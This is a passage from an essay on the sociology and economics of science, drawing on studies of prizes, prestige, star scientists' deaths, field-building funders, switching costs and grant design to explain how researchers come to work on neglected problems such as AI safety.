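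The quality of the work is the hardest thing to separate from prestige, because admired scientists have often earned their admiration. Recognition tends to attract more recognition, which sociologists call the "Matthew effect", after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. To find out how much of this effect is unrelated to quality, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014), in *Matthew*, studied papers that scientists had published before their appointment to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a great honour for an American biomedical researcher in mid-career. After the appointment, these papers gained citations relative to similar papers. Prestige was the likely cause, because the honour could not have made the papers any better. The increase was small and soon faded, but it was larger where the quality of a paper was uncertain and where the scientist had been less eminent.

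Readers therefore seem to rely on reputation most when they find the work itself hard to judge. If researchers choose subjects the same way, prestige should matter more for illegible problems than for legible ones, since a newcomer who can't assess a problem can still see who is working on it. But it's far from certain that they do, because a new subject may take up several years of someone's life, while citing a paper takes a minute.

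### Where a subject gets its prestige

The simplest source of prestige for a subject is a famous person. Popular Science's *The joys and sorrows of the Matthew Effect* describes how the names of famous scientists drew attention to innovative discoveries that would otherwise have struggled to get noticed. A well-known scientist can do the same for a whole subject by working on it or endorsing it, as several eventually did for AI safety.

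Prizes gain prestige from their early winners and then confer it on later ones. Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart (2018), in *Status Spillovers*, recount the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's argument that early winners such as Planck, Einstein and Bohr gave the Nobel Prize its standing by accepting it, and that later winners gained standing from the prize.

Journals, conferences, universities and employers also confer prestige on the people and organisations connected with them. A paper at a leading machine-learning conference impresses people partly because they know that reviewers reject most submissions. Graduate students gain standing from their departments, and law firms from the universities where they recruit. Researchers appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) stay at their own universities but may add "& HHMI" to their affiliation, so readers see the honour on the first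 page of their papers.

### How prestige draws researchers in

Prestige draws researchers to a subject most directly by improving their careers. An example is law and economics, which studies legal rules by asking how people will respond to them. Muehlhauser, drawing on a history by the political scientist Steven Teles, describes how the field moved from the edge of American legal scholarship to the mainstream by the 1980s. One fellowship programme paid economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows went on to academic posts. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, joked that he got tenure for telling bankruptcy scholars that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Easy discoveries clearly also attracted researchers to the field, but an easy discovery earns tenure only if senior colleagues respect that kind of work.

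Researchers can also use prestige to judge which subjects others are likely to move to. A scientist who moves to a new subject alone may find nobody competent to review her papers, interested in citing them or willing to hire her students. She therefore has reason to wait until others have moved, and they may be waiting for the same reason. A prominent newcomer can end the wait, because everyone sees the newcomer arrive and knows that everyone else has seen it. Reschke and colleagues give the example of IBM, which began selling personal computers in 1981. Software companies could not yet tell which technical approach was best, but they could guess that other companies would write programs for IBM's machine, and many of them did so too.

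Law schools behaved similarly. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had established law and economics, other schools felt pressure to keep up. Between 1986 and 1989 the John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative funder, paid for programmes at eight more, including Stanford, Columbia and Toronto. The foundation's money made this possible, but the eight would probably not all have wanted the programmes if the first three schools had been obscure.

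Finally, prestige can protect researchers from ridicule. Some people would work on a subject without any reward if they were sure their colleagues wouldn't laugh at them. In the early 1980s conservative students at mostly liberal American law schools founded the Federalist Society, and in Teles's account its debates and conferences reduced the stigma of conservative legal ideas. This protection matters most while a subject has little legitimacy. Once joining no longer invites ridicule, more prestige can attract researchers only by helping their careers or by persuading them that others will join too.

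### String theory and replication

String theory comes close to having prestige without legibility, which suggests that the two are different things. The theory describes all particles and forces, including gravity, as vibrations of tiny strings. Its most distinctive effects would probably appear only at energies far beyond the reach of any existing particle accelerator, so physicists cannot say whether decades of work have brought them closer to a true theory of nature. It has still attracted some of the most admired theorists alive. Edward Witten, the best known of them, won a Fields Medal in 1990, and several string theorists were among the first winners of the $3 million Fundamental Physics Prize in 2012. The physicist Lee Smolin has complained that young theorists felt they had to work on string theory if they wanted a career.

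String theory is still partly legible, because string theorists can check one another's mathematics and a student can usually find a well-defined calculation to start on. But string theorists lack a test of success for the theory as a whole. It is hard to name a prestigious subject with none of the four parts of legibility, perhaps because researchers must be able to judge something about a colleague's work before they can admire it.

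Replication, which means repeating a published experiment to see whether the result holds, is about as legible as research can be. The original paper sets out the question, the reason for asking it and the method, and researchers mostly agree on what would count as success. But replication has traditionally brought researchers little prestige. In a 2017 study, G. N. Martin and Richard Clarke examined the published policies of 1,151 psychology journals and found that only 3 per cent mentioned accepting replications.

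Scientists give most of the credit to whoever gets there first. *My scientific genealogy and the Toronto ACDC Laboratory, 1988–2022*, a biomedical researcher's account of a long career, calls this an "obsession" and suggests that somebody else would have found the structure of DNA within a year or two of Watson and Crick. If so, being first helped their reputations much more than the time saved helped science. A careful replication, by contrast, may help science more than it helps the person who does it.

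Attitudes to replication have since improved. In 2015 some 270 researchers reported in *Science* that they had repeated 100 psychology studies and got a statistically significant result in only 36 per cent of cases, compared with 97 per cent in the originals. This alarmed many psychologists and helped to make replication a respectable cause. Replication was no easier to understand or assess than before, so a change in legibility does not explain its better reputation.

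### What happens to a topic after a prize

The best large-scale evidence on prestige and research effort comes from scientific prizes. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, collected data on 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics its winner was known for, meaning those on which the winner had published at least ten papers. This gave them 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines to compare with topics not linked to a prize.

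Prize committees don't choose topics at random, and a topic that was already growing quickly would probably have kept growing without a prize. Jin and colleagues therefore matched each prizewinning topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown in the same way over the previous ten years. They used six measures of growth: the number of papers, the number of citations, the citations of the topic's leading scientists, the number of scientists who kept working on it, the number who published on it for the first time, and the number of "star" scientists, those among the 5 per cent most cited in the discipline.

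To find the matches, they compared topics on each measure in each of 11 years (the year of the prize and the ten before it). For each pair of topics, they calculated the difference between the logarithms of each measure in each year, squared it, and averaged the 66 results. They used this average to shortlist up to 40 similar topics for each prizewinner. A computer then chose five from each list so that the two groups as a whole showed no statistically significant difference on any measure in any of the 11 years.

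They separated in the year after the prize, and the gap was still widening ten years later.

| Measure | Prizewinning topics compared with their matches after ten years |
|---|---|
| Papers | 40% more |
| Citations | 33% more |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | 25% more |
| Scientists continuing to work on the topic | 55% more |
| New entrants | 37% more |
| Star scientists | 47% more |

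Nearly half of the new entrants were publishing for the first time, so the topics attracted students as well as established researchers. Most of the increase in citations came from additional papers, since citations per paper rose by only about 8 per cent.

Individual topics varied a lot around these averages. Only 60 per cent of the prizewinning topics outgrew their own matches, compared with about half expected by chance, so a prize is a fairly weak predictor of any one topic's future. This may be partly because of how Jin and colleagues defined a winning topic. Ten papers is not many for an eminent scientist, so some of the topics may have had little to do with the prizewinning work.

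### Whether money explains the growth

Extra grant money does not seem to explain why topics grow after a prize. Jin and colleagues checked this for 2,853 topics with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Before the prize, these topics had received about as much NIH funding as their matches or slightly less. Afterwards their funding stayed flat, but they still grew faster than their matches. The result was the same when every matched topic also had to have NIH funding.

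The check shows that the NIH, the largest funder of medical research, did not lead the way. But universities, charities, companies and other governments could all have helped pay for the newcomers' work without appearing in NIH records. Brian Uzzi, one of the three researchers, therefore goes further than the data allow when he says, in Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*, that there was no evidence for the common belief "that money drives science".

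The type of prize also mattered. Topics grew most when the prize honoured recent work. Uzzi's explanation is that a prize creates "the perception that it is a growth area", while a prize for something ten years old may suggest that the best opportunities are gone. Prizes specific to one discipline were also associated with more growth than general ones, even though a general prize may be better known to outsiders. Mathematicians, for example, usually regard the Fields Medal as more prestigious than the US National Medal of Science. With other features held constant, prize money was associated with about 2 per cent more growth in citations, compared with 5 per cent for a prize specific to one discipline. These results fit the idea that researchers respond more to their peers' opinion than to money or fame.

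### Did the prizes cause it?

Jin and colleagues call the relationship non-causal. The topics they used for comparison had the same past as the prizewinning ones, but a prize committee may know things about a topic's future that paper counts do not yet show. Its members go to conferences, read unpublished work and hear what their best students want to do next. *Science and prizes*, an essay on how committees choose, observes that committees that want to play it safe often wait for the wider community or leading experts to endorse a discovery. That endorsement may already be drawing researchers to the topic before the prize is awarded.

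The timing of the growth is another reason for doubt. In most sciences, thinking of a project, carrying it out and publishing it takes more than a year, so many of the extra papers in the first year after a prize must have come from work already under way. The later growth is easier to credit to the prize, since a student who chose her subject because of it would need several years to produce anything.

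But prize committees often have to choose between equally good candidates. The International Congress of Mathematicians acknowledged in 1994 that past Fields medallists were only some of a much larger group whose work had mattered at least as much. The more arbitrary the choice, the more reasonable it is to use the topics that missed out to estimate what would have happened to the winning topics without a prize.

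Even if prizes do cause growth, prestige may not be the whole explanation. A prize announcement usually describes what the winner discovered and why it matters, which makes the topic more legible to people in other fields. A recent discovery may also supply a new method, which gives researchers a place to start. A physicist who moves to a prizewinning topic could be seeking standing, or she could have read about it for the first time. The study is good evidence that researchers take up prizewinning topics, but weaker evidence of why, because it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

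### What a prize does to the winner's neighbours

Growth in a topic does not necessarily benefit everyone who works on it. Reschke and colleagues tracked citations to 23,336 papers by other scientists who worked on nearly the same questions as 393 new HHMI appointees. They found these papers with an algorithm that compares the keywords, titles and summaries of medical papers, and kept only those written well before the appointment. They matched each one with a paper on an unrelated subject from the same issue of the same journal. Citations to the two groups followed almost identical trends until the appointment. Afterwards the related papers received about 7 per cent fewer citations a year than expected, and their citations never recovered.

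The loss of citations was concentrated among the papers closest to the winner's work. Papers at least seven years old did not lose citations, and neither did papers by the winner's previous co-authors, presumably because the co-authors shared some of the credit. The winner's own earlier papers gained only a little in the study by Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, so the citations did not simply move to the winner.

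Reschke and colleagues suspect that other scientists were deferring to the winner. Once HHMI has honoured someone for work on a question, a rival may decide that the question now belongs to the winner's laboratory and choose a slightly different one. Citation data support this explanation, since citations from papers in the same narrow area fell by about 21 per cent and those from papers outside it by about 5 per cent.

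This is hard to reconcile with the growth that Jin and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. A topic in the prize study corresponds to a whole Wikipedia article, while a neighbourhood in the HHMI study is an average of 27 papers clustered around a single paper. A prize could bring researchers into a broad topic and also make them avoid the winner's own part of it. Citations to old papers can also fall as new papers appear. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them on the same data.

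The exception was the lowest 20 to 30 per cent of areas, where the neighbouring papers had few citations or had appeared in minor journals. There, an HHMI appointment increased the attention those papers received. In a new or obscure area, people take an honour as a sign that the subject is respectable, which benefits the neighbours. They need no such sign in an established area, where everyone already agrees that the work is worth doing, so they use the honour mainly to decide whose work to read. A field such as early AI safety would presumably have been among the exceptions, though this study looked only at biomedicine.

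### What happens when a star dies

A very prestigious researcher can keep others out of a subject just by being there. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at an average age of 61. They compared 3,076 small research areas where these scientists had worked to 31,142 similar areas whose eminent scientists were still alive.

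After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the area, while everyone else published nearly 9 per cent more. Within five years the newcomers had made up for all the lost output. The number of their papers that ranked among the most cited 1 per cent of all biomedical papers of their year rose by 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

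The star's death let in outsiders who had published little or nothing in the area before, and they produced most of the growth. They worked on the area's central questions but brought in ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited none of the area's earlier work rose by about 14 per cent, while the number that did cite it did not increase.

Outsiders more likely stayed away because they did not want to challenge such formidable figures than because the stars had been blocking their grants and papers. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on an NIH grant panel, and only three had edited a journal. Outsiders' papers rose by about 13 per cent in areas that had lost one of the more highly cited stars, and by a statistically insignificant 4 per cent in the others. Direct control by the stars' surviving collaborators may have mattered more, since outsiders did not arrive in greater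 numbers where more of an eminent star's collaborators had sat on grant panels.

These comparisons between areas are only correlations, as Azoulay and colleagues point out. Another possible explanation, less psychological, is that outsiders come to work on the questions a large laboratory leaves unfinished when it closes. The life sciences also consist of many small specialised groups, so the results may not apply to a field where hundreds of people work on one machine or where nobody is yet eminent enough to intimidate outsiders.

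Both studies suggest that the effect of prestige depends on who has it. A prestigious subject attracts people who hope to share in its prestige. But if most of that prestige belongs to one person, newcomers may expect to gain little of it.

### Funders who tried to build a field

In 2016, the funder now called Coefficient Giving was deciding how to support research on the risks of advanced AI, so Luke Muehlhauser looked at similar cases in history to learn how young fields gain standing. He concluded that the obvious methods, such as paying for conferences, fellowships, professorships and research centres, often work. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly but the other fields more quickly, and he warns that some of his impressions may be wrong.

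Bioethics is the most striking success Muehlhauser describes. Until the 1960s American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics, but most of them took little interest in it. Then heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, raised both new and old moral questions, and theologians and philosophers began to work on them full-time. Foundations and government agencies supported this work, and Muehlhauser estimates that $10–20 million over about a decade played a major part in transforming the field. The Rockefeller Foundation helped to start the first important institute, the Hastings Center. The Kennedy Foundation paid for another, the Kennedy Institute, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

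Bioethicists were the ones who had already studied the relevant questions when government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s. They also had a textbook ready when medical schools decided to teach the subject. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent required one. Much of the bioethicists' standing came from outside medicine, and many doctors resented it.

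Geriatrics grew more slowly and at greater expense. In the early 1980s the John A. Hartford Foundation decided to focus almost entirely on the specialty, which was small for a country with so many people nearing old age. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million for research, training centres, awards and new courses. It also worked with its grantees to get questions about geriatrics into medical licensing exams, which gave every medical school a reason to teach the subject whether or not its professors admired it.

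Muehlhauser is fairly sure that the specialty owes much of the speed of its growth in the United States to this money. The foundation secured the specialty's place in medical education and greatly increased the number of people trained in it. But if American doctors view geriatrics at all as the Norwegian doctors do, the foundation did not give it much prestige. A funder can apparently enlarge a legitimate field without making it prestigious, at least if it funds the field for 30 years.

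### What went wrong in cryonics and nanotechnology

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology remained very small fields despite decades of committed support. Cryonics companies have frozen only about 250 people since the 1960s, by Muehlhauser's count. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler made molecular nanotechnology famous with his proposal for tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom, but the US government largely left him out when it expanded its support for nanotechnology in 2003. Most of what is now called nanotechnology is more conventional chemistry and materials science.

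Muehlhauser suspects that advocates of both fields made the same mistakes. They wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and the resulting publicity annoyed scientists in the nearest established fields, cryobiology and chemistry. Some of these scientists also believed, wrongly, that the publicity had brought in a lot of money. The advocates made things worse by speaking dismissively of the people whose help they needed most.

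The established scientists then tried to keep the newcomers out. According to a history by one cryonicist, who may well be biased, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds, passed over colleagues with links to cryonics for promotion in their professional societies, and changed the societies' rules to keep others with such links from joining. They also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. A young cryobiologist who was curious about cryonics would have had good reason to keep quiet about it.

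Muehlhauser also gives a simpler explanation. Perhaps both fields failed to grow because most scientists doubted that they could do what their advocates promised. He is very uncertain whether the quarrels made any difference, and two failures are too few to settle the question.

Bioethics grew even though it also annoyed people in a neighbouring field. Doctors complained that outsiders without medical training were telling them what to do. The difference may be that American doctors had largely neglected medical ethics, while cryobiologists and chemists were already working on the subjects that the newcomers wanted to change. Judges and officials also asked bioethicists for their opinion, and bioethicists, unlike advocates of cryonics, did not have to show that they could revive anyone.

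Evidence from Europe gives this explanation some support. European hospitals adopted the same new technologies, but European medical societies never gave up their authority over ethics. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, argues that this is why European bioethicists remained second-tier authorities. In the Netherlands, the doctors' association negotiated the rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities and did not involve bioethicists in any major decision.

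## How researchers choose between problems, and what it costs to move them

Legibility and prestige can both attract a researcher to a problem, but she also has to consider how many other people are working on it. If hundreds of them want the same result, she is unlikely to reach it first and may do better on a problem with fewer people on it. Philosophers of science have used this idea to explain why researchers don't all do the same thing.

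### How the pursuit of credit spreads researchers out

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of its crystals, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so each chemist has good reason to use them. But if every chemist does, nobody builds models, and the community fails whenever model-building is the only method that would have worked.

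Now suppose that the chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery. Kitcher assumes that if a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize. A chemist's chance of winning is then her method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. If n of the N chemists use X-rays, one of them gains by switching to models when

p₂(N − n + 1)/(N − n + 1) > p₁(n)/n

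Here p₁(n) is the chance that X-rays succeed with n people working on them, and p₂ is the same for models. Chemists keep switching until nobody can gain by it. If each method needs only a few people to come close to its full chance of success, the number who end up using X-rays is about

n* = p₁N/(p₁ + p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ now stand for those full chances. With 100 chemists, a 50 per cent chance for X-rays and a 30 per cent chance for models, about 62 choose X-rays and 38 build models. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of finding the structure rises from 50 to nearly 80 per cent. The prize-seekers have done better than chemists who simply wanted to use the best method.

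This doesn't always work, because some methods achieve almost nothing until enough people are using them. A chemist who left the X-ray group to try such a method alone would have very little chance of the prize, so nobody wants to leave first, and the community can get stuck on X-rays. Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory director, who can take a group of students with her when she switches. Jacob Tsimerman's new institute could do something similar for AI safety by letting several mathematicians move together.

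### When the spread is good for science

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) defends the priority rule, which gives most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, as a way of allocating effort between research programmes. The rule works well when a second success adds little. For example, finding the structure of a molecule twice is not much more useful than finding it once.

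Suppose that one programme has a 60 per cent chance of success and an independent rival has a 20 per cent chance. If every success earned full credit, the stronger programme could expect three times as much credit as the weaker one. But both succeed 12 per cent of the time, and the priority rule then gives credit only to the first. If each is equally likely to be first, the stronger programme's chance of credit falls to 54 per cent and the weaker one's to 14 per cent. The ratio rises to almost four to one, so more people join the stronger programme. That is good for science if the weaker programme's success matters only when the stronger one fails.

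Some duplication is still worthwhile. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out that nobody knows in advance which project will succeed, so society usually benefits from having several under way. The benefit is smaller when the projects resemble one another, as many of the entries to ARC's contest did, because similar projects tend to succeed or fail together.

The case for the priority rule also assumes that the first result is right. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that first results are often doubtful and that the rule discourages the replications that would test them. In a field where many findings fail to replicate, the second team to get a result may contribute nearly as much as the first.

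Competition can also make the first result less reliable. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein studied biologists who work out the shapes of proteins. A public database records objective measures of each structure's quality. The most promising structures attracted the most competition, and biologists finished them faster and less well. The relationship was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Kitcher's model leaves out this effect of crowding, because his chemists compete for a prize but never rush their work.

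### A worked example

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how legibility and prestige could change the way researchers divide themselves between two problems. Suppose that n researchers have a chance of n/(n + k) of solving a problem. The number k measures difficulty, since k researchers have an even chance. If they succeed, they share a credit of V equally, so each of them expects

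V × n/(n + k) ÷ n = V/(n + k)

There are 100 researchers, who can choose between an established problem with V = 3 and k = 10 and a neglected one with V = 1 and k = 30. If m of them choose the neglected problem, 100 − m work on the established one. Nobody gains by moving when both problems offer the same expected credit:

3/(100 − m + 10) = 1/(m + 30)

Multiplying out gives 3m + 90 = 110 − m, so m = 5. Only five people work on the neglected problem.

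Suppose someone explains the neglected problem clearly enough that researchers lower their estimate of k from 30 to 15. Then 3(m + 15) = 110 − m, which gives m = 16.25, or about 16 people. If the problem's prestige rises instead, so that V = 2 while k stays at 30, then 3(m + 30) = 2(110 − m) and m = 26. With both changes, 3(m + 15) = 2(110 − m) and m = 35.

| Change to the neglected problem | Researchers who choose it | Chance that they solve it, if k is really 30 |
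|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 14% |
| Greater legibility (k seems to be 15) | 16 | 35% |
| Greater prestige (V = 2) | 26 | 46% |
| Both | 35 | 54% |

The number of researchers on the established problem falls from 95 to 65 between the first row and the last, but their chance of solving it falls only from 90 to 87 per cent.

In this example, the pursuit of credit leaves far too few people on the neglected problem. If the original credits of 3 and 1 are also what the two solutions are worth to society, the best division puts 40 people on the neglected problem. Five would be the right number only if its solution were worth 1/27 as much as the other one. The 95th researcher on the established problem expects as much credit as any of her colleagues, but she adds only about a tenth of that amount to the expected value of the research. The rest is credit that her colleagues would otherwise expect to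 receive. The fifth researcher on the neglected problem adds value equal to nearly nine-tenths of the credit she expects.

The gain from legibility lasts only if the clear explanation was accurate. If k is still 30, each of the 16 can expect only 1/46, compared with about 1/31 on the established problem, and some of them will leave when they find out. If k was really 15 and researchers had overestimated the difficulty, the 16 will stay. The gain from prestige doesn't depend on how hard the problem is, because colleagues decide how much credit to give for a solution.

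Because the numbers are invented, they cannot show whether prestige matters more than legibility. The model also assumes that everyone is equally talented, knows how many people are working on each problem and cares only about credit. Each new researcher adds less than the one before, so there is no critical mass. A group that fails earns nothing, whereas real researchers can publish partial results. The number of researchers is fixed at 100, so no students enter the field. V does not change with the number of people who choose a problem, though in practice a subject can gain standing as it grows. The least realistic assumption may be that researchers can change problems at no cost.

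### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

Researchers who change problems usually lose output, recognition or income, and this loss is called a switching cost. Kitcher mentions "difficulties of retraining" at the end of his paper but does not include them in his algebra.

The best estimate of what it costs to move researchers comes from biomedicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied calls for proposals in which the NIH set aside money, typically $2–3 million, for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. For each call, he looked at the money on offer, how similar the topic was to a scientist's earlier work, and whether the scientist applied. A scientist who applies for something far from her usual work presumably thinks the money justifies the trouble. From many such decisions, and after allowing for the competition each applicant expected, Myers estimated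 how much funding makes up for a given change of direction.

Getting scientists to change what they work on takes a lot of money. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, his own summary of the research, Myers (2019) estimates that changing a scientist's work by 30 per cent takes roughly $4 million in expected funding. Changes of that size are common in his data, but $4 million is much more than any of the NIH's usual grants. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), measured the change differently and found that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers considered small, required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

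*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that scientists responded much more to a topic's similarity to their earlier work than to the amount of money. Being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A funding call therefore mostly attracts the few people already working on something very close to its topic.

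The $4 million pays for staff, equipment and experiments rather than going to the scientist personally, and the NIH gets research in return. Myers also found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. His estimate is therefore better evidence of how reluctant scientists are to move than of the loss to science when they do.

Myers also checked whether the grants changed what people studied. The NIH has experts in a scientific subject rate each proposal, but the money comes from the budget for a particular disease, so two equally good proposals can have different chances of funding for reasons unrelated to the proposals themselves. Myers used these differences to compare scientists who won grants with similar applicants who didn't. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects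 faded after four or five years. Perhaps the winners went back to their old subjects when the money ran out, or the other applicants found other ways to fund similar work.

It is unclear how far these figures apply to AI safety. A biologist who changes subject may need new animals and equipment, but a machine-learning researcher who takes up interpretability can keep most of her tools. This may help explain why so many safety papers come from people with no visible tie to the field's own organisations. A philosopher or pure mathematician would have more to learn.

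If similarity matters as much as Myers found, a funder might move more people by showing them that a problem is close to their own work than by offering more money. The UK AI Security Institute tried to show learning theorists such a connection. This only works if the problem really is close. Otherwise, people who recognize the vocabulary may apply for a grant without having the skills to do the research.

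### How work fares after a move

Researchers have good reason to be reluctant to switch problems, because their work tends to have less impact when they do. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured this using millions of papers published between 1970 and 2020. They compared the journals that each paper cited with the journals that its authors had cited in the previous three years. A paper scored 0 if the two mixes of journals were identical and 1 if they had no overlap. They then checked whether the paper was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field that year.

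About 7 per cent of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work reached the top 5 per cent, compared with only about 2 per cent of those furthest from it. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and in patents, and has grown over the past five decades. Papers far from their authors' earlier work were also less likely to be published in a journal.

Researchers may change subject when their work is going badly, which could explain the penalty even if moving itself does no harm. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that researchers had not planned for. When a journal retracts a paper, scientists who were building on it may have to do something else. The Covid-19 pandemic drew people from many fields to a single urgent problem. In both cases, the researchers who moved further had less impact. This makes it more likely that moving causes the penalty, though researchers still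 chose how far to move.

The pivot penalty may be smaller over a whole career than for a single paper. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper thought that the researchers had not sufficiently explored the benefits of moving, and suggested that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result. A newcomer's first paper could well be her worst, and her third might justify the effort.

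Citations are also an imperfect measure because they depend partly on reputation. A respected chemist who publishes her first paper on AI safety may get few citations because nobody in AI safety has heard of her. A move that is bad for her career can still be good for science, because an average paper on a problem with five researchers may contribute more than a better paper on a problem with hundreds.

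There is little sign so far that language models have made it easier for researchers to learn a new subject. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a January 2026 study of 41 million papers, in which scientists who used AI produced over three times as many papers as those who did not. The AI tools favoured well-tried fields over new ideas, though this could change, since many of the papers are older than today's models. The difference in output may also arise partly because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner. For now, AI seems to have mainly helped people do more of what they were already doing.

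### Why funders came to prefer grants to prizes

A funder who wants more people to work on a neglected problem can offer a prize for solving it or give out grants upfront. A prize can attract people the funder doesn't know, and it costs almost nothing if nobody wins. When Netflix offered $1 million in 2006 for a better way to recommend films, more than 2,000 teams entered. But Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, note that Netflix had a large dataset and a single exact measure of success. They argue that grants work better when a funder cannot specify in advance what a solution would look like. A prize like Netflix's is therefore an option only for problems with a very legible test of success.

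The usual explanation for why grants replaced prizes is that equipment became expensive and scientists needed money before they had results. Hanson (1998), in *Patterns of Patronage*, proposes that the patrons changed as well. A patron can pay for results, as with a prize, or for effort, as with a grant or a salary. Paying for effort requires somebody to judge beforehand who deserves the money, and patrons usually left that to the leaders of scientific societies. Hanson suspects that these leaders liked grants because grants gave them more freedom in spending the money.

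The British Association for the Advancement of Science is one of his examples. Its founder announced plans for prize competitions in 1831, but its leaders set up grants instead, and most of the money went repeatedly to the same ten insiders. In traditional prize competitions, the entries were anonymous and the judges could not win.

Hanson tested the idea on a survey of 135 eighteenth-century scientific societies, of which 47 paid for results and 20 for effort. He fitted a statistical model to the 91 societies with enough data and used it to predict how a society would behave if its patron were a government that was neither local nor autocratic, like the main funders of basic research today. If such a society was devoted entirely to science and paid for either results or effort, the model predicted an 83 per cent chance that it paid only for effort. With a private patron, the chance was 4.5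 per cent.

These predictions rest on very little data, since only five of the 135 societies paid for effort alone. Hanson also had to assume that the type of patron affected the method of payment, not the reverse, and he accepts that governments may have preferred grants because grants are better. He says the Paris Academy of Sciences went against the will of a donor, Baron de Montyon, by turning prize money into grants that its leaders could award in secret, but Azoulay and Li say the academy used the money to help promising scientists who were not yet well established.

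AI safety does not fit Hanson's pattern. Its largest funders are private, but they give far more in grants than in prizes. Azoulay and Li's explanation seems better, because few AI safety problems have a test of success exact enough for a large prize.

Hanson's argument suggests that grants might put newcomers to a field at a disadvantage. The winner of an anonymous contest needs only a good answer, but a grant applicant has to persuade someone that she is likely to find one, and the easiest evidence to offer is a record of similar work. According to KEI's *Robin Hanson on "Why Grants Won Over Prizes in Science"* (2007), a report of a talk he gave, outsiders have historically favoured prizes and scientists with established reputations have favoured grants. A researcher who has just changed subject resembles an outsider, even if she was eminent in her old field.

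### Established researchers and students

It costs less to bring students into a new area than established researchers, because students have to learn some subject anyway and have little earlier work to abandon. Azoulay and Li take Myers's results to suggest that a funder who wants work in a new area would spend less by supporting younger scientists. In 2019 Myers knew of no grant whose purpose was simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. Fellowships such as MATS now do something close to this for people early in their careers.

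But students are less able to take risks. For *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham asked a nationally representative sample of American academics how a hypothetical grant, its length and size varied at random, would change their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on anyone else. These are survey answers rather than real decisions, but it makes sense that five years of funding would not reassure someone who needs a permanent job afterward. A young researcher may therefore be easy to attract to a new field but still choose one of its safer problems, where she can be fairly sure of a publishable result.

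Students need supervisors who understand their work, so few can take up a neglected problem until some established researchers have moved to it. It may be worth paying the high price of moving those researchers, because each can then train several students who never have to switch. Tenured professors are good candidates, because they can keep their jobs through a few years of weaker papers.

The NIH did something like this for genetics in 1958, when it created a panel of distinguished scientists to review proposals in the subject. According to Azoulay and Li, the panel also organised symposia and published volumes that set out the main methods, which gave newcomers standards to follow. Applications increased about tenfold over the next 20 years, but genetics was advancing quickly, so many of the applicants would have applied anyway.

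Established researchers still account for some of the movement between subjects, especially closely related ones. In the study by Azoulay and colleagues, for example, outsiders moved into an eminent scientist's field after the scientist died. A funder in a hurry may have to rely on established researchers, since students take years to train. For problems far from any established subject, most of the new effort will probably have to come from students, so it will arrive late.

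## How field growth strengthens and then weakens both effects

The first students to take up a neglected problem have no textbook and few possible supervisors, and reviewers may not understand their papers. But one of these students writes an introduction, another releases a benchmark, and a few become professors and take on students of their own. This makes the subject more legible and respectable, so more people join and add to it in the same way.

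In the earlier example of 100 researchers choosing between two problems, every newcomer made the problem she chose less attractive, because she shared the credit with everyone already there. In a very small field, a newcomer's textbook or benchmark may help the others more than her competition hurts them. Later arrivals help less, since a second textbook is less useful to students than the first, but they still compete for credit.

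In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur observed a related change in co-authorship in eight fields. Early on, authors worked in small groups that shared no co-authors. As each field developed, most of these groups joined into one large network. A student who enters at that stage can reach many more possible supervisors and reviewers.

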